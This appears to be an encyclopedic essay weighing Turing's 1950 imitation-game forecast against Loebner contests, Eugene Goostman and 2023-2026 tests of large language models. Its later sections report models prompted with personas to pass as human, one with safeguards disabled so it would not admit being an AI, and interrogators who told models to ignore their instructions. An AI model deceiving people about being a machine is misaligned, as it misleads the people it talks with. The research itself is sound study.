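The scoring also differed from that of Turing's game. The judges knew that each pair contained one human and one machine, but they could label each witness human, machine or "unsure", and some called both witnesses human. Judge 20, who did this with Goostman and a woman, would have had to choose between them in Turing's game and might well have chosen correctly. Judge 30 took Goostman for a teenager and the man paired with it for a machine, which is a clear win for Goostman under either rule. Forcing a choice could have lowered Goostman's score, or raised it if unsure judges had guessed wrong. Goostman exceeded the threshold by only one verdict, so this difference in scoring leaves the result in doubt.

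Critics complained most about the persona. A judge who thinks he is talking to a foreign child will forgive odd grammar, ignorance and sudden changes of subject. PARRY had used the same kind of trick, and one program in the 1991 contest had played a seven-year-old. The organisers made the disguise more believable by telling judges that the hidden humans might include children and non-native speakers of English. The disguise worked as intended on Judge 30, who put Goostman down as a non-native speaker. Judge 20 was also fooled, but thought Goostman was an adult native speaker.

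The persona doesn't disqualify Goostman from meeting the forecast, because Turing put no limit on the kind of person a machine may imitate and expected it to use tricks. But it does make the success narrower, because not knowing an answer gives a machine away only if the person it imitates ought to know it, and a 13-year-old ought to know less than an adult. The human witnesses were also less helpful to the interrogator than Turing's, who tries to help, because the organisers asked them to be themselves and to keep their identities private.

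Warwick and Shah conceded that their judges were mostly very well educated and "not really the 'average interrogators' that Turing imagined". They thought a jury of twelve computer scientists or other experts would probably have kept the machine below 30 per cent. Neither point counts much against the forecast. The evidence suggests that Goostman was somewhere near Turing's threshold in 2014, perhaps above or below it. Even if it was above, this came nearly sixty-four years after the prediction, rather than the "about fifty years" Turing gave.

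### Who thought Turing was too optimistic

Moor had the most direct grounds for calling Turing too optimistic, since he had run the contest held on Turing's target date. Oppy and Dowe reached the same verdict from a decade of Loebner transcripts. They wrote that a range of "not-very-subtle" questions had easily exposed the programs. In their view, the programs were nowhere near the standard Turing envisaged, and he would surely have been disappointed.

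Other people judged the state of the whole field. French (2000), in *The Turing Test: the first 50 years*, wrote that scientists had gone from "unbridled optimism" in the 1960s to recognising the immense difficulties ahead, and Saygin and colleagues still called the prediction a challenge in the same year. The computer scientist Jim Gray, who had no stake in the contest, took a similar view in *What Next?* (Gray, 1999), his lecture on receiving the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize. He thought that engineers had largely realised Charles Babbage's vision of computing but were still "some distance from passing the Turing Test". His remark supports Moor only indirectly, because it concerns the full test, which sets a higher bar than Turing's forecast.

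Many others were also too optimistic. The organisers of the first Loebner contest told *The Guardian* in 1991 that they were confident a system would pass within ten to twenty years, but the contest still had no winner by 2011. Salon's John Sundman recalled that around 1970 Minsky and other researchers had expected to solve the problem of artificial intelligence within a decade. Turing's forecast was cautious compared with these. He allowed fifty years, at a time when hardly any computers existed, and predicted a much weaker result.

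### Two defences of the forecast

Turing was about right on hardware, an accuracy that *Variations of the Turing Test in the Age of Internet and Virtual Reality* (2009) calls impressive. But this makes the failure of his prediction about conversation harder to excuse, since by 2000 programmers had the machine he had asked for and still couldn't make it converse. Perhaps nobody could have done so with so little storage, in which case he also underestimated what the task required. The contests don't show whether the obstacle was storage or programming. ALICE's prepared answers were closer to writing the whole programme by hand than to educating a child machine, as Turing preferred, so we can infer little from its failure about what his method could have done with the same hardware.

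The other defence is that the contests attracted hobbyists, so their failure doesn't show what was possible. The leading laboratories did stay away. Dennett wrote that passing the test was not a sensible project for serious AI research because it required "too much Disney and not enough science". Moor made the milder point that many AI scientists worked on projects unrelated to human conversation. Sundman suspected that AI scientists had lost interest in passing the test because they had found out they couldn't do it.

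Sundman's explanation is unkind, but the researchers' statements partly support it. The committee that planned the 1991 contest included Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, and took advice from Allen Newell, an AI pioneer. It restricted the topics because it realised that no program had any chance of passing Turing's original test. Shieber, who worked on language processing, wrote in 1994 that a direct attempt at a valid test was out of the question for a long time. These researchers expected programs to fail the test, so they were not turning down an easy one.

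Dennett gave Salon another reason for staying away, saying that a laboratory would not enter a "truly competent" language system in a contest where a hobbyist's program could beat it. This is a fair complaint about the rules, which by then let judges ask anything but did not make them ask hard questions. It also implies that the serious systems of the day were no better than the hobbyists' at seeming human for a few minutes, which was all Turing's forecast required.

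## Tests of large language models, 2023 to 2026

Researchers began testing large language models at the imitation game in 2023 and ran far more games than any of the contests had. Most of the early tests used the two-party game, so their results must be converted before they can be compared with Turing's forecast.

### Two-party tests

The largest test was Human or Not, an online game from 2023 whose results Wellyanto and colleagues summarise. More than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either another person or one of several language models. Each model had a persona prompt, which told it to answer as a particular kind of person. Players judged their partner correctly in 68 per cent of games overall, but in only 60 per cent of games against a bot.

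The bots would probably have narrowly missed Turing's 70 per cent threshold in a three-party game, even though players recognised them only 60 per cent of the time. If half the games were against bots, players recognised humans 76 per cent of the time, and the conversion formula then gives an expected identification rate of about 75 per cent. The two-minute limit is only half a minute shorter than the time each witness would get in Turing's test, where two witnesses share five minutes.

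GPT-4 did better in a public online test run by two cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, found that interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human in 49.7 per cent of games when it used its most successful prompt. They judged real people to be human in 66 per cent of games, ELIZA in 22 per cent and the older model GPT-3.5 in 20 per cent. GPT-4's result converts to an expected identification rate of just over 60 per cent, which is within Turing's threshold. This figure is slightly favourable to GPT-4, because the best of several prompts may have scored highest partly by luck.

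The formula gives an identification rate of about 80 per cent for ELIZA. When the same researchers later entered ELIZA in a real three-party game, interrogators identified it as the machine 77 per cent of the time. The two figures are close, but one program is a weak test of the formula.

In a follow-up two-party study, interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54 per cent of the time. If they judged real people to be human about as often as in the earlier study, their rate of correct identification was about 59 per cent. This result was decent indirect evidence that GPT-4 could do what Turing predicted, though no one had yet shown it in his three-party game.

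### The three-party tests in San Diego

The direct evidence comes from *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), which appeared as a preprint in March 2025 and in the journal PNAS in May 2026. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates (average age 21) and 158 workers from the online platform Prolific (average age 39). Each person played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as witness.

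The interrogator saw two conversations side by side on a split screen, one with a person and one with a machine, and had five minutes for both. The machines replied after a delay that depended on the length of the messages, so that instant answers would not give them away. At the end, the interrogator said which witness was human, how confident they were, and why. The researchers analysed 1,023 games, which had a median length of eight messages in a little over four minutes.

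The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa each played under two prompts. The plain prompt told the model it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator it was human. The persona prompt also told it to answer as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Both prompts supplied facts that a human witness would know, such as recent news and the rules of the game. The table gives win rates, meaning the share of games in which interrogators picked the machine as the human.

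| Machine | Undergraduates | Online workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, both models fooled interrogators far more often than the 30 per cent of games that Turing's forecast requires. Interrogators correctly identified GPT-4.5 in only 27 per cent of games, while the forecast allowed up to 70 per cent. Each interrogator met GPT-4.5 with the persona at most once, so its 254 verdicts came from 254 people. The margin of error is between five and six points either way, too small to change this result.

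Both models also met the 50 per cent criterion, although the evidence for LLaMa is weaker. Its 45 per cent win rate among undergraduates was not significantly below chance, which is compatible with undergraduates being unable to tell it from a person but doesn't prove it. GPT-4.5 did significantly better than chance in both groups, so interrogators evidently noticed a difference between it and a person but drew the wrong conclusion. This makes its success slightly awkward for a test of whether people can tell the two apart. If people learned to distrust whatever made GPT-4.5 seem human, its win rate could fall quickly.

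Without the persona, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa met Turing's 30 per cent threshold overall, with 36 and 38 per cent, but missed the 50 per cent criterion. Their margins of error extend just below 30 per cent, so even the first result is slightly uncertain. Both models fell short of Turing's threshold among undergraduates but cleared it among online workers, who are probably closer to his "average interrogator" than psychology students at one university.

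The researchers then repeated the test with 205 online workers, who played 396 fifteen-minute games that interrogators could not end early. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. With the persona prompt, GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its games and LLaMa 56 per cent, while ELIZA won 17 per cent. LLaMa and ELIZA both did worse than they had in five-minute games with online workers, which suggests that extra time helps interrogators somewhat, although the samples are too small to be sure. Both language models still scored well above Turing's threshold.

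### What ELIZA's score means

Online workers picked ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, over a real person in 20 of 73 five-minute games, or 27 per cent. Turing's threshold of 30 per cent is well within the margin of error, so one couldn't rule out from this sample alone that ELIZA does what he predicted.

Some of these interrogators were probably careless or easily fooled, but Jones and Bergen found that many had picked ELIZA because it did not behave as they expected an AI to. One interrogator called it sarcastic, and another doubted that an AI would be so rude. People who know modern chatbots expect a machine to be fluent, polite and helpful. ELIZA mostly turns a person's words into questions, so it comes across as an uninterested person.

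Interrogators in 1966 or 2000 had no such expectation, so ELIZA's score in 2025, which was partly due to the success of later machines, does not show that the forecast came true early. Judges used to recognize programs by their evasive answers. At Dartmouth in January 2000, they did not mistake any program for a person, even though those programs were more elaborate than ELIZA.

ELIZA's score does make a narrow success less impressive. Without a persona, GPT-4.5 reached Turing's threshold overall but did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. This doesn't weaken the persona results, because both models won more than twice as often as ELIZA.

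### Tests in which interrogators found the machine

Interrogators usually identified the language model in two other three-party tests. Temtsin and colleagues ran untimed games in which interrogators identified GPT-4-Turbo 36 times out of 37. They also describe a test by Restrepo Echavarría in which interrogators had seven minutes and identified GPT-4 in 9 of 10 games.

The smaller test is weak evidence by itself. If a machine were exactly at Turing's threshold, interrogators would still be right in at least nine games out of ten about 15 per cent of the time. The chance of their being right in at least 36 games out of 37 is only about 3 in 100,000, so GPT-4-Turbo, as used in that study, was clearly short of the threshold.

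The newer models used in San Diego explain part of the difference, but GPT-4 had already done well enough in two-party games to suggest that it would meet Turing's threshold. The prompt probably matters more. Jones and Bergen tried five prompts on seven models before choosing their persona and their two main models. Without that persona, GPT-4.5's win rate fell by half. Undergraduates identified GPT-4o, which had only the plain prompt, as the machine 83 per cent of the time, which is much closer to the result for GPT-4-Turbo.

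The interrogators may explain some of the remaining difference in results. Temtsin's participants came from one university community, as did the San Diego undergraduates, who did better than online workers against every machine. Jones and Bergen suggest that students could draw on knowledge they shared with the human witness, such as current slang or where to have lunch on campus. Students also asked more questions about logic and mathematics.

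Time looks less important, since it made no significant difference in Temtsin's games, and the fifteen-minute games in San Diego still favoured the machines.

A Finnish study from September 2026 gives stronger evidence that a model can pass as human under long questioning. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tested ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish, with no time limit. They expected Finns to identify it, since models train on much less Finnish than English and everyday spoken Finnish differs considerably from the written language. Thirty-six people completed the game, in sessions of 30 to 100 minutes. Each judge asked at least three questions and saw both answers to each question at the same time.

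In their final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were so unsure that the researchers counted them as undecided. Even if those three had guessed correctly, the identification rate would have been 56 per cent. The sample is too small to show that the judges performed at chance, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models succeed only because five-minute conversations are so short.

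The judges' assumptions about machines misled them. Judges cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author 23 times and were right only twice. The researchers gave the model one real advantage by telling it to match the length of the human's answer, which removed a clue that an interrogator in Turing's game could have used.

In a much larger study, *Turing-like tests for language and vision* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026), judges read all or part of a finished conversation and labelled each speaker as human or AI. They correctly labelled the humans 66 per cent of the time and the AIs only 47 per cent. Unlike Turing's interrogator, these judges could not ask questions, and nobody in the conversations had been trying to unmask a machine, which may have made the AIs harder to identify.

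The same researchers ran a live three-party test with GPT-3.5-Turbo, and the judges were right in all ten conversations, after two or three questions on average. In three of the ten, the human was pretending to be the machine, so only seven resemble Turing's game. A later version with 188 trials used LLaMA-3-70B with its safeguards disabled, so that it would not refuse questions or announce that it was an AI. The judges made some mistakes in this version, though they still did better when they could ask more questions. Zhang's 47 per cent therefore can't be used to score the forecast, and the live results fit the other studies, in which judges identified older models that hadn't been set up to hide what they were.

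### Objections to the successes

Many critics attribute the models' success to the persona prompt. The models' lower scores without it support this view, and Bergen partly agrees. In PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, he said that the models can appear human-like but may be less able to work out what that would take. Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs some instructions, and that a model with no prompt would fail for the trivial reason that it would admit to being an AI. They add that developers could train a model to behave the same way without a prompt.

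The Finnish study weakens the objection further. Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to ChatGPT 5.2, asked it to suggest a prompt, and used the result, adding only the instruction about length. The suggested prompt called for brief, hesitant and sometimes evasive answers, so by 2026 at least one model could generate its own instructions for seeming human.

The objection matters much more to a claim about the model's intelligence than to Turing's forecast. He predicted that people would be able to programme a computer to play the game well, and a page of instructions is a minimal form of programming. The persona resembles Eugene Goostman's, but it excused fewer mistakes because it was a young person and, in half of the study, competed against real students of about the same age.

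Another complaint is that the interrogators had no training and no incentive to be right. The students received course credit and the online workers were paid regardless of their accuracy. Turing specified an average interrogator, so the lack of training is not a defect. It is also unclear whether knowledge of language models would have helped. In Jones and Bergen's first study, people who knew more about language models were more accurate, but in the three-party games neither such knowledge nor frequent use of chatbots made a consistent difference. Zhang and colleagues found that AI experts were better at recognising AI responses, so a panel of specialists might well have done better.

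The lack of a reward for interrogators is a fairer objection, and Jones and Bergen suggest testing the effect of one. Still, the interrogators tried hard enough to identify ELIZA as a machine in 77 per cent of five-minute games and 83 per cent of fifteen-minute ones. For GPT-4.5 to fall short of Turing's prediction, a reward would have to raise their accuracy from 27 per cent to more than 70 per cent.

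Better tactics might help interrogators more than money would. Interrogators were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or tried to override the machine's instructions, for example by telling it to ignore them. Few tried either tactic, and those who did may have been better interrogators anyway. Interrogators made small talk in 61 percent of games.

A related complaint is that interrogators judged style and hardly tested intelligence. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent of games, and most often cited the witness's use of language as the reason for their verdict. eWeek's *OpenAI Model Fools People Into Thinking It’s Human 73% of Exchanges* cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who had written in *Science* that the test reflects human assumptions more than it measures intelligence.

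Jones and Bergen accept much of this, and suggest that the test now measures how humanlike a machine seems. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen explains that the models won by making the kinds of mistakes a person would make, much as Turing had expected a machine to get sums wrong on purpose. But the researchers also argue that tricks of style can't fully explain the result, because the machine has to seem more human than a real person in the same game. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a machine that beats the person on style will win if the interrogator attends only to style.

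The complaint does not refute Turing's forecast, because he predicted how often interrogators would be right without saying what they would ask or how they would decide. He may have imagined harder questions about chess and poetry, but the San Diego interrogators were free to ask them.

### Judgements of the prediction since 2023

Few commentators have assessed Turing's prediction separately from the Turing test. The Conversation's *AI is closer than ever to passing the Turing test for intelligence*, written before the three-party results, quoted his 70 per cent figure and concluded that no AI had yet succeeded under the conditions he set, though a few had come close. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) overstated his claim by describing him as predicting that a learning machine would pass the test by the end of the century.

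Jones and Bergen say that a machine has passed for the first time. Wellyanto and colleagues say success at the game was out of reach for nearly seventy years, until language models changed that. On either account, Turing was right about what a computer could do, but it took longer than he predicted. The first three-party, five-minute result clearly above his threshold came in March 2025, about 25 years late, and required a far larger machine than he expected.

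Temtsin and colleagues say it is premature to claim that language models have passed the Turing test, but their argument is about the full test rather than Turing's 1950 prediction.

Other sceptics accept the result but dismiss the test. In October 2025, a meeting in London marked the 75th anniversary of Turing's paper. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, conceded there that they arguably pass, Communications of the ACM reported. Speakers wanted to retire the test because people are too easily fooled. The New World's *Was the Turing Test always meaningless?* drew the same lesson from the meeting, and pointed out that some of ELIZA's users had taken it for a human in the 1960s.

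But those users were off their guard, unlike an interrogator in Turing's game. If people were as easy to fool when they knew one witness was a machine, the programs of 2000 should have met Turing's threshold, but they fell far short of it.
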